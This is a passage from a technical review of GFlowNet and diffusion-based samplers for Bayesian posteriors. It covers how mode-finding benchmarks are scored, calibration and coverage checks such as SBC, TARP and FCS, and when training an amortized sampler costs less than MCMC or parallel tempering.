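Most of these results are counts of modes, but benchmarks define modes differently. On the deceptive grids, each top-reward cell counts as a mode. The 676 cells on the smaller grid form only four separate blocks, and the 1,296 on the larger one form 16. Once a sampler reaches a block, it can find many more modes by moving to neighboring cells. The blocks also mirror one another, so a network can apply the pattern it learns along one axis to the others, but a posterior over causal graphs may have no such symmetry.

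The string task has 60 preset targets, so a sampler that finds 45 has missed 15. In the molecule and peptide tasks, a mode is usually any sufficiently distinct object above a reward threshold, and nobody knows how many exist. Finding 5,228 modes is better than finding 706, but 5,228 could be nearly all of them or a tiny fraction. Many of these tasks also sharpen the reward by raising it to a power, as high as 8 for RNA.

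Counting the best objects also ignores the weaker hypotheses, which may together hold most of a posterior's probability. Shen and colleagues therefore chose biological tasks small enough to enumerate, so they could compare the whole distribution of sampled rewards with the correct one. But a sampler can match that distribution and still sample some objects too often and others with the same reward too rarely. In larger spaces, training never visits most objects, so the sampler's accuracy depends on how well the network generalizes.

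The most relevant test so far is the earlier one by Whitammer and colleagues on posteriors over causal graphs, where off-policy exploration greatly reduced the error. But even the largest of those posteriors covered only 29,281 graphs, few enough for training to visit a large share of them. With 10^18 graphs, a single isolated graph could hold half the probability, and if the graphs around it provided no evidence of this, none of these methods would find it except by luck.

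The benchmarks are good evidence that on-policy training alone risks missing modes that are far apart, and that directed exploration usually finds more high-reward objects for the same effort. They don't measure what fraction of an unfamiliar posterior a sampler has missed. Random steps and replay take little enough compute to use by default. Negative Reinforce Dynamics is a sensible next addition because it needs no second network, and a Teacher is worth training when the sampler still seems to be missing regions.

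For a posterior, it may help even more to train on hypotheses from other sources, such as experts or MCMC runs started far apart. The backward policy can turn any of these hypotheses into a training trajectory, even if the sampler would almost never have built it. A supplied hypothesis also reveals a gap in the sampler's coverage if it has a substantial reward but the sampler gives it almost no probability, although more systematic tests for missing modes are still necessary. Such gaps matter most when the sampler's output is used to estimate risk, because the missing hypothesis may be the one that predicts harm.

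## Checking a trained sampler for error and overconfidence

A sampler can have a low training loss and still miss a mode, so we need separate checks. The errors these checks can reveal depend largely on where the test hypotheses come from. If they all come from the sampler, they can't include any hypothesis it never produces.

### Comparing every probability

In a small space, we can calculate the sampler's exact distribution. The empty object has probability 1, and the forward policy divides each partial object's probability among the objects that can follow it. Whitammer and colleagues did this for causal graphs with up to five nodes. The computation grows in proportion to the number of partial objects and steps, so it is infeasible for ten nodes.

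The collapsed sampler in the worked example produces {a}, {b} and {a,b} with probabilities 0, 4/7 and 3/7, while the posterior probabilities are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Three measures of the error are:

- Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences: 0.24. This is also the largest possible error in the probability of any yes-or-no claim about the hypotheses. Here the worst case is the claim that a matters, which gets 43% instead of 67%.
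- Reverse KL: 0.24.
- Forward KL: infinite, because the sampler gives {a} no probability at all.

### Checking a sample of objects

In a larger space we can still estimate the sampler's probability for any one object x. We take x apart several times with the backward policy and average P_F(τ)/P_B(τ | x) over the resulting trajectories. For {a,b} and the collapsed sampler, half of these trajectories add a first and contribute 0, while the other half add b first and contribute (3/7)/(1/2) = 6/7. The average is 3/7, which is the sampler's exact probability for {a,b}.

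A common check correlates log probability with log reward over a set of test objects. In a correct sampler, log probability equals log reward minus log Z, so the points lie on a line with a slope of 1. The correlation only measures how closely the points fit a rising line, whatever its slope. A sampler that wrongly squared the rewards in the example would have probabilities of 1/14, 4/14 and 9/14, giving a perfect correlation but a slope of 2. The slope is therefore worth reporting too. A missing mode appears as a point far below the line only if the test set includes an object from that mode.

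The bounds on log Z have a similar weakness. For the collapsed sampler, the lower bound is log 3.5 = 1.25, below the true value of log 6 = 1.79, but it doesn't reveal the error because it is computed from the sampler's own trajectories. The upper bound, which averages over the target instead, is infinite. If the sampler added *a* first with probability one in a million, the upper bound would be 6.87 and the lower bound would still be 1.25, a gap wide enough to expose the problem.

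The upper bound is difficult to compute because it requires posterior samples. Simulated datasets can supply them, as they do when we train an amortized network with the forward KL.

Effective sample size measures how unequal the importance weights are. For N trajectories with weights w, the effective fraction is

ESS/N = (sum of w)² / (N × sum of w²)

This measure of how even the weights are is 1 when all N weights are equal and close to 1/N when one dominates. Chen and colleagues reported a median of 99.8% for tables of zeros and ones. On the 56 sets of totals that were hardest for the hand-designed methods, their network raised the median from 10.3% to 94.1%.

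The collapsed sampler also scores 100%, because both of its trajectories have a weight of 3.5. The one-in-a-million version has a true effective fraction of about 0.0006%, but a run of 1,000 samples would almost certainly contain no trajectory that starts with a, and would again show 100%. Chen and colleagues warn that the estimate misses such rare, heavy weights. They also proved that near the correct distribution, −log(ESS/N), the variance of log w and twice the reverse KL are nearly equal. For the untrained sampler in the example, the three values are 0.054, 0.061 and 0.059. So if the log-variance loss is already low, a good effective sample size on the same samples adds little evidence.

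### Flow consistency in subgraphs

Flow consistency in subgraphs (FCS) compares probabilities within small groups of objects, where the normalizing constant Z cancels. *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) defines the measure. We pick a random group, rescale the sampler's probabilities and the rewards so that each set adds up to 1 within the group, and calculate the total variation distance between the two resulting distributions. FCS is the average of this distance over many groups.

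For the pair {b} and {a,b}, the collapsed sampler's rescaled probabilities are 4/7 and 3/7, while the correct probabilities, proportional to reward, are 2/5 and 3/5. The total variation between them is 0.17. For the two pairs that include {a}, it is 0.33 and 0.25. The average over the three pairs is the FCS, 0.25, which is close to the true total variation of 0.24 over all the sets. On tasks small enough to compute the true total variation, its rank correlation with FCS was 0.99 for sets and 0.90 for sequences, and FCS was up to about a thousand times faster to compute.

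FCS is zero only for a correct sampler, provided that every group can be drawn. The team draws its groups from batches of sampled trajectories, which can hide a missing mode. Suppose a sampler never produced {a} but produced {b} and {a,b} in the correct ratio of 2 to 3. Groups drawn from its own output would give an FCS of 0, although the total variation would be 1/6. A more random policy would soon sample {a} in this example, but in a large space it might never sample a rare object with a high reward.

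| Check | Correct sampler | Collapsed sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0 | 0.24 |
| Forward KL | 0 | Infinite |
| Lower bound on log Z | 1.79 | 1.25 |
| Upper bound on log Z | 1.79 | Infinite |
| Effective fraction | 100% | 100% |
| FCS over all pairs | 0 | 0.25 |
| FCS over the sampler's own output | 0 | 0.17 |

The team also proved a bound on total variation that uses FCS, but it can't be used to certify a sampler in a large space. One term is the largest error on any group, multiplied by the number of objects and divided by twice the group size. For the 10^18 graphs on ten nodes, this term makes the bound useless unless the sampler is already almost exactly right.

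FCS is still clearly better than counting high-reward objects. The forward-looking loss gives the correct distribution only if training fixes the forward-looking flow, F̃, at 1 for every finished object. Da Silva and colleagues proved that otherwise the sampler can reach zero loss while producing each object x in proportion to R(x) × F̃(x). If F̃ settled at 2 for {a,b} and 1 for the other two sets, the sampler would produce {a,b} two-thirds of the time.

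In their experiments, samplers without this constraint found far more high-reward objects than trajectory balance did. They also scored 100% on the accuracy measure of Shen and colleagues, while trajectory balance scored between 81% and 97%. But FCS showed that only trajectory balance had learned the right distribution. The team has reason to believe that some of the original experiments with the forward-looking loss also left out the constraint, so the high counts of high-reward objects reported there may be weak evidence of good posterior sampling. *Signal from Structure* (2026) later used FCS on graph problems and found that forward-looking samplers did worse than the others even when the target was nearly uniform.

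### Distributions that a graph network can't represent

Some errors remain no matter how long the network trains, because it can't represent the correct policy. Samplers that build graphs often use a graph neural network, which describes each node by repeatedly combining its features with those of its neighbors. If two nodes have identical features and matching surroundings, they get identical descriptions. A policy that scores each possible new edge from the descriptions of its two ends must give some different edges the same score.

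da Silva and colleagues tested this on graphs with eight identical nodes, each connected to three others. The sampler could add one of two edges, leading to graphs with rewards of 0.1 and 0.9. The standard policy gave each a probability of 0.5, an error of 0.4, and training never improved it. A "look-ahead" policy, which also reads a description of the graph that each step would produce, learned the right probabilities. The extra computation is worthwhile only when such ambiguities matter. For trees, the team proved that an ordinary graph network can approximate any distribution under mild conditions.

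*Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* solves the problem by letting the policy use the history of the trajectory. Two nodes that look alike now may have gained their edges at different times, which lets the policy tell them apart. In a similar two-graph test, this policy matched every target from 10–90 to 90–10. Neither remedy should be necessary for causal graphs if the network receives each node's name as a feature, because no two nodes then look alike. The problem is more likely to affect molecules with many identical atoms.

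### The amortization gap

When one network serves many datasets, it may also give a poor answer for a particular dataset even though it could represent a better one. Write q(·|D) for the network's approximate posterior given data D, and q* for the best approximation to the true posterior within the same family. The error splits into two parts:

KL(q(·|D) ‖ p(·|D)) = KL(q* ‖ p(·|D)) + amortization gap

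The toy posterior with modes at Left and Right shows the difference between approximation error and the amortization gap. The approximation concentrated on one mode had a reverse KL of 0.63, and the one spread evenly had 0.91. The approximation error is 0.63, the lowest reverse KL this family can reach. If a shared network produced the even spread for this dataset, the amortization gap would be 0.91 − 0.63 = 0.28. A GFlowNet trained on a single dataset has no such gap, though it also shares its parameters between partial objects.

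*Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) separated the two parts of the error in variational autoencoders, which are networks that learn a compressed description of data along with a way to infer it. It found that the error often came from the shared inference network rather than from an approximating family that was too simple, partly because the rest of the model had learned to suit the approximation. That can't happen in scientific inference with a fixed prior and likelihood, so the result doesn't show which part will be larger there. More recent studies usually test the total error and show that the same network can do well on one dataset and badly on another.

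### Testing calibration on simulated data

When we simulate a dataset, we know which hypothesis generated it, and this hypothesis comes from the prior, not from the sampler. Simulation-based calibration (SBC) uses this fact:

1. Draw a hypothesis from the prior and simulate a dataset from it.
2. Draw 99 hypotheses from the sampler for that dataset.
3. Rank the true hypothesis among them by some numerical quantity, such as the size of an effect.
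4. Repeat for hundreds of simulated datasets.

If the sampler is exact, the true hypothesis is one more draw from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. With an overconfident sampler, the true hypothesis takes the lowest and highest ranks too often.

Coverage tests use the same simulations. For each dataset, we find the smallest region that contains 90% of the sampler's probability and check whether the truth is inside. Suppose it is in 70 of 100 datasets. A calibrated sampler would average 90, with a standard error of 3, so chance can't plausibly explain the shortfall. The sampler is overconfident, and we should treat its "90%" regions as roughly 70% regions. This test can also reveal missing modes. If a sampler always found only one of two equally probable modes, its 90% regions would contain the truth about 45% of the time.

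Finding the smallest region requires the sampler's probability for each hypothesis, which some generative models can't supply. Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*, introduced a test that needs only samples, called TARP (Tests of Accuracy with Random Points). For each simulated dataset:

1. Choose a reference point in the space of hypotheses.
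2. Measure the distance from it to the true hypothesis.
3. Calculate f, the fraction of the sampler's hypotheses that are closer to the reference point than the truth is.

If 620 of 1,000 samples are closer, f is 0.62. Over many datasets, f should be below 0.9 for 90% of them, below 0.5 for half of them, and so on. If f is below 0.9 for only 70 of 100 datasets, the sampler has failed the test at that level.

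The usual TARP plot compares these percentages with a diagonal line. When the reference points are far from the posterior, an overconfident sampler's curve is above the diagonal at low levels and below it at high ones. This happens because the sampler's hypotheses are all at about the same distance from the reference point, so the truth tends to be either closer than nearly all of them or farther away. *A Simulation Based Inference Approach to Modelling of Type Ia Supernova Populations* (2026) reads a curve below the diagonal as overconfident and one above it as underconfident, which is too simple in this case.

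Both SBC and coverage tests can miss a sampler that ignores the data and always returns the prior. The true hypothesis and the samples then both come from the prior, so the ranks are uniform and the coverage is perfect. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, 2022) fixes this by also ranking hypotheses by their likelihood. The true hypothesis generated the data, so it usually fits them better than random draws from the prior, and it ranks high too often. TARP has the same problem unless its reference points depend on the data.

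Lemos and colleagues proved that if coverage is correct for every such choice of reference points, the sampler's posterior is exact. Their proof assumes continuous parameters and a sampler that gives some probability to every region where the true posterior does. In practice, we can only try a few ways of choosing the points.

*From Mice to Trains* (2026) uses simulation-based calibration (SBC) to check amortized inference on graph data one parameter at a time. This can miss errors in how parameters combine. Suppose exactly one of two causes matters, and each is equally likely. A sampler that flipped a separate fair coin for each cause would pass both individual checks, but half of its hypotheses would include both causes or neither.

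### How common overconfidence is

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) ran the most extensive of these coverage studies in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* They tested neural posterior estimation, which trains a network to output a posterior for any dataset, along with several other neural methods and two non-neural ones. The seven benchmarks included models of epidemics, queues, predator and prey populations, and gravitational waves. Training sets ranged from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations.

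For methods that handle any dataset, the team trained five networks at each size and measured coverage on at least 5,000 new simulations. This took roughly 200 CPU days per method. Other methods have to start again for each dataset, so the team ran them separately on 300 datasets, which took roughly 2,800 CPU days per method. A GFlowNet trained for one dataset would also need a new training run for every simulated dataset.

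Every method was overconfident in at least one setting. The problem was worse with few simulations and with methods that start again for each dataset, but even the largest training sets didn't always prevent it. None of the methods is therefore safe by default, though the results don't show that they are usually overconfident. The benchmarks had at most three parameters, and the authors expected similar or worse behavior with more.

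Methods that repeatedly narrow the range of simulations can make an early mistake permanent. *Simulation-based inference for neutron star pulse profile modeling* (2026) describes one that stops simulating parameter values the current posterior rules out. If that posterior is too narrow, later training includes no simulations from the region it wrongly excluded. The method therefore includes a coverage test, which can run after every round and needs no extra simulations.

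Delaunoy (2024) argues in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* that overconfidence is worse for science than underconfidence, because an interval that is too narrow can wrongly refute a theory, whereas one that is too wide only fails to refute it. The thesis develops a training penalty called balancing, which usually produced posteriors that were either close to calibrated or too wide. When simulations are scarce, it instead recommends Bayesian neural networks, which average over many plausible settings of the network's parameters. These also reduced overconfidence.

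An overly wide sampler is more harmful when its samples inform a decision. By spreading probability over implausible hypotheses, it can make a safe action look risky and lead someone to reject it.

### Why good average calibration is not enough

SBC and coverage tests average over all the datasets that the prior could generate, but we usually care about one real dataset. If the 90% regions contain the truth every time for half of the datasets and 80% of the time for the other half, the average is 90%, as it should be.

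Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, test the sampler near the real data instead. They draw a hypothesis from the sampler's posterior for the real data, simulate a second dataset from it, and rank that hypothesis among samples from the posterior given both datasets. The last step must use both because even an exact sampler would fail if it used only the simulated data. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) explains that exact Bayesian inference is calibrated when the true hypotheses come from the prior, but not when they come from the posterior.

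Säilynoja and colleagues applied the test to two neuroscience models of decision-making, each with its own amortized network. Both networks passed ordinary SBC. On two real datasets, one network had at most minor problems, but the other was badly miscalibrated for one parameter, the average time the brain takes to encode what it sees. In a separate experiment with MCMC, 500 rounds of ordinary SBC found no problem with either of two equivalent ways to write a model, but each failed the new test on one of two datasets. Säilynoja and colleagues describe passing the new test as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a posterior.

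All these tests simulate data from the assumed model, so none of them can show that the model is right. If the outcome in the worked example depended on a third cause, c, a sampler over {a}, {b} and {a,b} could pass every test and still give the wrong answer. A wrong model can also cause computational error, because real data may be unlike anything in the network's training set. Säilynoja and colleagues note that amortized methods have no performance guarantee in that situation. We therefore need separate checks of how well the model's predictions match real observations.

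### Correcting the samples

Importance weighting corrects a sampler without retraining it. Each trajectory gets the weight w(τ), which is larger for trajectories the sampler produces too rarely. The untrained sampler in the worked example produces its four trajectories equally often, with weights of 4, 8, 6 and 6. The weights sum to 24, so {a} gets 4/24, {b} gets 8/24 and {a,b} gets 12/24, exactly the posterior. The effective fraction is 95%, so 1,000 weighted samples are equivalent to about 950 from a perfect sampler. But weighting can't correct the collapsed sampler, because its weights are all equal.

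When a few weights are much larger than the rest, the weighted estimate depends mostly on those samples. Pareto-smoothed importance sampling replaces the largest weights with smoother values and reports k̂, an estimate of how heavy their tail is. *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models* (2025) tried this on datasets from several people. The method could correct the network's posterior for one person, but for two others k̂ was too high for the correction to be reliable. A high k̂ is a useful sign that the correction has failed, but k̂ can't detect a mode that no sample reached.

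Refinement continues training on the one dataset of interest. It can remove the amortization gap, but not the error due to the approximating family. The result also depends on the loss. In the Left–Right example, refining with the reverse KL would close the gap by concentrating probability on one mode instead of spreading it evenly.

An ensemble averages the posteriors of several networks. Hermans and colleagues found that an ensemble of five networks trained from different random starts had higher coverage than a single network did on average, though it could still be overconfident. Training each network on a different random resample of the data did not always help. An ensemble helps much less when all its members tend to miss the same mode, as is also true of several GFlowNets trained together.

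If a network's 97% regions contain the truth in 90% of simulations, we can also relabel them as 90% regions. This takes almost no computation, but it only corrects coverage on average over simulated datasets.

Self-consistency losses let us train on real data even when we don't know which hypothesis generated the data. If q is the exact posterior, then by Bayes' rule P(h) × P(D | h) / q(h | D) equals Z for every hypothesis h. So we can compute this ratio for several hypotheses and penalize the variance of its logarithm, as the log-variance loss does for a GFlowNet. This can adapt an amortized network to real datasets that differ from its simulations, if we can calculate the likelihood. But like on-policy GFlowNet training, it can miss a mode if the hypotheses come only from q, so some should come from another source, such as the prior.

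## Deciding between an amortized sampler, MCMC and a diffusion-based sampler

A trained sampler can pass every check and still waste computation if MCMC would have produced equally good samples with less. Whether training a network is worthwhile depends mainly on how often we will use it and how well MCMC samples from the same posterior.

### The break-even count

A network becomes cheaper than MCMC after this many queries:

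break-even count = training cost / (MCMC cost per query − network cost per query)

Suppose training an amortized sampler takes 100 GPU-hours, MCMC takes 1 GPU-hour per dataset, and the trained network takes almost no compute to run. The amortized sampler then uses less compute in total only after about 100 datasets. Someone with 20 datasets would use 100 GPU-hours for training to avoid 20 GPU-hours of MCMC.

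This assumes that one network serves all the datasets. A GFlowNet trained on a single posterior has to be retrained for the next dataset, so each query only adds another independent sample from the same posterior. If MCMC needs two seconds per independent sample, 100 GPU-hours of training takes as long as drawing 180,000 samples, but a thousand are enough to estimate an arrow's probability to within a few percentage points. So for a single dataset, the usual reason to train a network is that MCMC gets stuck, not that it is slow. Chen and colleagues note that training a separate GFlowNet for each set of row and column totals would take far more computation than any hand-designed method, so they trained one network for all of them.

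Calibration tests count as queries too. If a scientist has one real dataset and also wants to test the sampler on 500 simulated ones, there are 501 posteriors to sample, which may be enough to justify an amortized network.

*Scaling Autoregressive Models for Lattice Thermodynamics* (2026) reports training and sampling times for networks that sample arrangements of atoms or spins on a grid. One network covers a whole range of temperatures and chemical conditions, while MCMC has to start again for each condition. For a copper–gold alloy, the faster type of network took 12 hours to train and about 0.03 minutes to sample each condition. For 2,500 conditions, this network takes less total time than MCMC if MCMC needs more than about 0.3 minutes per condition. With only 25 conditions, MCMC would have to take more than 29 minutes each. The slower type of network took 60 hours to train, which raises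 both thresholds about fivefold.

Faster MCMC also raises the break-even count. Cosmologists now often replace a slow likelihood with an emulator, a neural network that approximates it. *Posterior sampling in the Age of Emulators* (2026) compared five MCMC methods that used emulators on a GPU, and all ran much faster than conventional analyses. If an emulator cut the hour per dataset in the first example to a minute, the break-even count would rise from 100 to 6,000, unless training also became faster.

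### What MCMC does well

MCMC is exact in the long run, so its estimates keep improving as the walk continues. If a trained network produces {a} 20% of the time instead of 17%, drawing more samples doesn't correct the error. With MCMC, we can also start several walks in different places and check whether they agree, for example with the Gelman–Rubin statistic. If they disagree, they need more time, but they may agree only because they all missed the same mode.

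Simple MCMC is also a weak baseline. *Progressive Tempering Sampler with Diffusion* (Rissanen, OuYang and colleagues, 2025) calls parallel tempering, which runs several walks at different temperatures, the state of the art in MCMC. The walk at temperature T samples from a flatter distribution, made by raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. In the version of the Left–Middle–Right posterior where Middle has a probability of one in a million, an ordinary walk needs about two million steps to get from Left to Right, while a walk at temperature 4 needs about 108.

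Occasionally, the method proposes that two walks swap positions. If the cold walk is at Left and the hot one is at Right, the swap always succeeds, because the two positions are equally probable. The cold walk has then changed modes without passing through Middle. If the hot walk is at Middle, the swap succeeds only about once in 19,000 attempts, so the cold walk still visits Middle as rarely as it should.

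Parallel tempering applies to graphs, since it needs only rewards and a way to make small changes, and graphs have both. So Jain and colleagues went too far in 2023 when they argued that improved MCMC methods work only for certain classes of distributions and don't apply to objects such as graphs. But tempering is very unlikely to find a mode whose neighbors have no higher reward than other graphs. Suppose one graph out of 10^18 holds half the probability and the rest share the other half equally. At temperature 4, that graph's share is about 3 in 100 trillion, so a chain at that temperature would almost never land on it.

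Sequential Monte Carlo moves a population of samples from a distribution that is easy to sample to the target through a series of intermediate distributions. At each stage, it copies samples with high weights and makes a few MCMC steps. It also estimates Z, which ordinary MCMC does not.

For continuous hypotheses, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses the gradient of the log reward to propose long moves that it usually accepts. *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* points out that discrete spaces have no equally general method. Gradient-informed discrete samplers come closest. If the formula for the log reward also accepts fractional inputs, a single gradient estimates how much every small change would raise or lower it. The sampler proposes the promising changes more often, and an accept-or-reject step keeps the result exact. With 576 magnetic spins, one gradient replaces 576 evaluations.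 These samplers don't work with a score that comes from a lookup table, because it has no gradient. Their moves are also still small, so distant modes remain hard to reach.

### Generalizing to unseen modes

The main argument for a network over MCMC is that it can infer where unseen modes are from the pattern of those it has found. This assumes that GFlowNets generalize to objects they never visited, which Atanackovic and Bengio (2024) tested in *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*. They used all 72,296 graphs with up to seven nodes, where each node has one of two colors. This set is small enough to compute the sampler's exact distribution in about ten seconds. The easiest of three main rewards depended on the number of nodes of each color, and the hardest on groups of four nodes, all connected to each other, in which at least three had the same color.

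To make the test demanding, the researchers held out randomly chosen graphs with at least six nodes, along with everything the sampler could build from them. In some experiments, they trained a network directly on the correct flows or the correct forward policy, which removes any difficulty caused by exploration or the GFlowNet loss. In others, they shuffled the rewards among the graphs to measure how much harder it is to train a network when the rewards have no pattern.

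They concluded that the functions a GFlowNet has to learn contain structure that helps it generalize. One reason is that a flow combines the rewards of many objects. In the worked example, the flow of 2.5 through {a} includes the reward of {a} and half the reward of {a,b}. Shuffling the rewards therefore leaves some structure in the flows, because the construction graph still determines which rewards each flow combines.

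These experiments show that a network can fill gaps in a familiar region, but the argument for amortization also requires evidence that it can find a separate mode. A held-out graph with six nodes closely resembles many five-node graphs in the training set, and Atanackovic and Bengio acknowledge that the correct flows used for training already included the rewards of the held-out graphs. They also found that GFlowNets are sensitive to off-policy training and to training on a fixed dataset. This complicates the case for off-policy exploration, although exploration did help greatly on small causal-graph posteriors. Mixing outside trajectories with the sampler's own is probably safer than relying on outside trajectories alone.

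Chen and colleagues provide the best later evidence. They tested their network on tables of zeros and ones with up to 870 rows, using totals it had never seen. Once the network has filled in some rows, the remaining rows form a smaller problem of the same kind, so every training table contains many practice problems. This is close to the best case for generalization, and posteriors over scientific hypotheses rarely have such a regular structure.

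### How a diffusion-based sampler learns

A diffusion-based sampler handles continuous hypotheses, such as the strengths of causal effects or the positions of atoms. It starts from a fixed point or from random noise and makes perhaps 128 small moves, each combining a learned push, called the drift, with fresh random noise. It learns the drift from a reward that we can compute at any point. It can't learn the way an image generator does, by adding noise to real images and learning to remove it, because it has no examples from the target.

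Continuous GFlowNet theory (Lahlou et al., 2023) treats each move of a diffusion sampler as a building step, so a partial object is a position at a given time. The forward policy adds the drift and the noise, and the backward policy is a fixed random process that leads from a finished hypothesis back to the start. The trajectory balance condition keeps its form, although densities replace probabilities and integrals replace sums in the theory.

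Suppose a hypothesis is a single number x with reward R(x) = exp(−(x − 2)²/2). The posterior is then a bell curve centered on 2, and Z is about 2.51. An untrained sampler with no drift starts at 0 and ends in a bell curve of the same width centered on 0, whose density we can call p₀(x). If the backward policy is the same random process, conditioned on where it ended, the route cancels out of the ratio:

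w(τ) = R(x) × P_B(τ | x) / P_F(τ) = R(x) / p₀(x)

This ratio is 18.5 for a path that ends at 2 and 0.34 for one that ends at 0, so the sampler produces paths ending at 2 too rarely and paths ending at 0 too often. With a constant drift of 2 per unit of time, the ratio is 2.51 for every path, so the sampler is correct.

### Routes to the right drift

The most direct way to train the sampler is to simulate whole paths, compute the reverse KL, and differentiate through every step. This uses a lot of memory, and the sampler can miss modes because the reverse KL penalizes missed modes only weakly. The log-variance loss, trajectory balance and detailed balance avoid differentiating through the simulation and can learn from paths generated by another method. These losses still require simulated paths, according to the review in *No Trick, No Treat* (He, Du and colleagues, 2025).

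Many of these samplers also give the network the gradient of the log reward at its current position, so even an untrained sampler behaves like Langevin dynamics, a form of MCMC that moves uphill with some noise. He, Du and colleagues removed the gradient on a two-dimensional mixture of 40 Gaussians. With trajectory balance, the upper bound on log Z, which rises when a sampler misses modes, went from 1.4 to 23. The untrained sampler had covered every mode, so training made it lose some. Giving the network the log reward itself instead of the gradient didn't help.

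After the network learned to copy a well-trained sampler, it could continue training without the gradient. The upper bound then stayed at 0.45 with trajectory balance but rose to 3.0 with the reverse KL. The off-policy losses are therefore better at refining a good sampler, but they still need one to start from.

The gradient takes a lot of compute because the sampler has to evaluate the target at every move. For the benchmark in *Beyond ELBOs*, Blessing, Jia and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion-based samplers with 40,000 updates, 2,000 paths per update and 128 moves per path. With these settings, a method that evaluates the target at every move would evaluate it about 10 billion times.

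Adjoint sampling reduces this cost by learning repeatedly from each evaluation. Havens, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Adjoint Sampling*, define a terminal cost, g(x) = log p₀(x) − log R(x), and train in rounds:

1. Run the current sampler, store the endpoints, and compute the gradient of g once at each.
2. Pick a stored endpoint and a random time, and draw a position that the driftless process might have passed through at that time on its way there.
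3. Train the drift at that position toward the negative of the stored gradient.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times before running the sampler again.

In the example, the gradient of g is −2 everywhere, so one round gives the correct drift of 2. With several modes, the gradient varies and the endpoints at first come from the wrong distribution, so the drift has to improve over many rounds. Havens and colleagues proved, under their assumptions, that the procedure is stationary only at the correct drift. They also used it to train one network to generate the shapes of many different molecules, the setting where amortization helps most.

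The objective is still a reverse KL and the endpoints come from the sampler, so in practice the sampler may never find a distant mode. *Adjoint Schrödinger Bridge Sampler* (Liu, Choi et al., 2025) extends the method to arbitrary starting distributions. *Non-equilibrium Annealed Adjoint Sampler* (Choi, Chen et al., 2025) starts from a process that already moves toward high-reward regions, which could help with exploration. All these versions need a differentiable reward.

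### Diffusion in discrete spaces

Gaussian noise doesn't suit strings or sets, so discrete diffusion samplers usually mask one component after another until none are visible, and learn to fill them back in. *MDNS* (2025) trains such a sampler by treating the filling-in as a random process whose jump rates the network controls.

In the worked example, we begin with both causes marked "unknown" and reveal them in random order. If a comes first, the correct sampler includes it with probability 4/6, then includes b with probability 3/4. If b comes first, the probabilities are 5/6 and 3/5. Either way, {a,b} has probability 1/2. This is a GFlowNet with a different construction graph and a uniform backward policy. Leaving a cause out is now a separate step, so every hypothesis can be built in two orders, which removes the path-counting bias. However, this format takes more steps. A causal graph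 on ten nodes has 90 possible arrows, so building it can take up to 90 decisions even if the finished graph has only 12 arrows, and the sampler must also avoid choices that form a loop.

Differentiating through all these steps takes too much memory for long processes. *Scalable Discrete Diffusion Samplers* (Sanokowski, Berghammer and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using either a policy gradient or importance weights, and its samplers outperformed popular autoregressive ones on Ising models. *Discrete diffusion samplers and bridges* (2026) adds off-policy training. Mode collapse has remained a problem, but *Fixed-point neural samplers on discrete spaces* (He, Blessing and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new training method substantially reduces it and scales to amortized sampling on grids with up to 2,500 sites.

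### Benchmarks against MCMC and sequential Monte Carlo

Blessing and colleagues compared about a dozen methods on targets with up to 1,600 dimensions, and none was best on every target. For targets that were distributions over small images, they scored how evenly the samples covered ten classes, from 0 for a single class to 1 for perfect balance. Sequential Monte Carlo scored 0.87 on 196-dimensional images of digits, where four diffusion-based samplers scored between 0.80 and 0.82, but it scored 0 on 784-dimensional images of clothing, where the diffusion-based samplers scored about 0.6.

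The team traced this collapse to the copying step. In high dimensions, a few samples get nearly all the weight, and their copies replace the rest. Skipping this step preserved more modes but gave a worse lower bound on log Z.

Variational inference with a mixture of Gaussians often outperformed much more complex samplers on real statistical posteriors. On a 61-dimensional sonar problem, it reached a lower bound of −108.7 (higher is better), compared with −111.4 for sequential Monte Carlo and −121 to −153 for three of the five diffusion-based samplers. The lower bound doesn't detect missed modes, so these results are better evidence of accuracy within a mode than of coverage. The mixture method also ran out of memory on the 1,600-dimensional problem.

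Rissanen and colleagues ran parallel tempering and then trained an ordinary diffusion model on its samples, a baseline that earlier comparisons had mostly left out. The table compares this baseline with samplers that learn from the reward alone. The error is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the samples would have to move to match the target. Many-Well is an artificial 32-dimensional target with many modes, and LJ-55 describes 55 interacting particles in 165 dimensions.

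| Method | Many-Well error | Evaluations | LJ-55 error | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel tempering, then a diffusion model | 5.04 | 8 million | 1.82 | 165,000 |
| FAB (normalizing flow) | 5.70 | 7.2 billion | Failed | – |
| DDS (diffusion, reverse KL) | 7.60 | 1.1 billion | Failed | – |
| iDEM (diffusion, importance sampling) | 8.30 | 18 billion | 1.95 | 13 billion |
| BNEM (diffusion, learned energy) | 8.41 | 18 billion | 1.76 | 6.4 billion |

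On Many-Well, the two-stage baseline was more accurate than every sampler that learned from the reward alone, even though those samplers used roughly 140 to 2,250 times as many evaluations. On LJ-55, BNEM was slightly more accurate than the baseline but used nearly 39,000 times as many evaluations. On a two-dimensional mixture of 40 Gaussians, FAB had a lower average error than the baseline and used only about five times as many evaluations.

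This undermines the usual case for learning from the reward alone. The two-stage method also ends with a network that produces independent samples with little compute, so using MCMC doesn't rule out amortization. But the comparison didn't include adjoint sampling, which aims to cut the number of evaluations. LJ-55 was also easy for MCMC. Rissanen and colleagues note that the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), a standard gradient-based method, mixes on it in only 4,000 steps.

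Other targets that look difficult have turned out to be similarly easy. *Exact Global MCMC with Denoising Diffusion* (2026) revisited a 550-dimensional posterior over neural network weights, previously used to test a sampler that adds long jumps to local moves. That sampler never accepted a jump on this target, so the jumps only added computation. MALA with a well-chosen step size covered the posterior without them, so beating a badly tuned walk on such a target is very little evidence that a neural sampler is useful.

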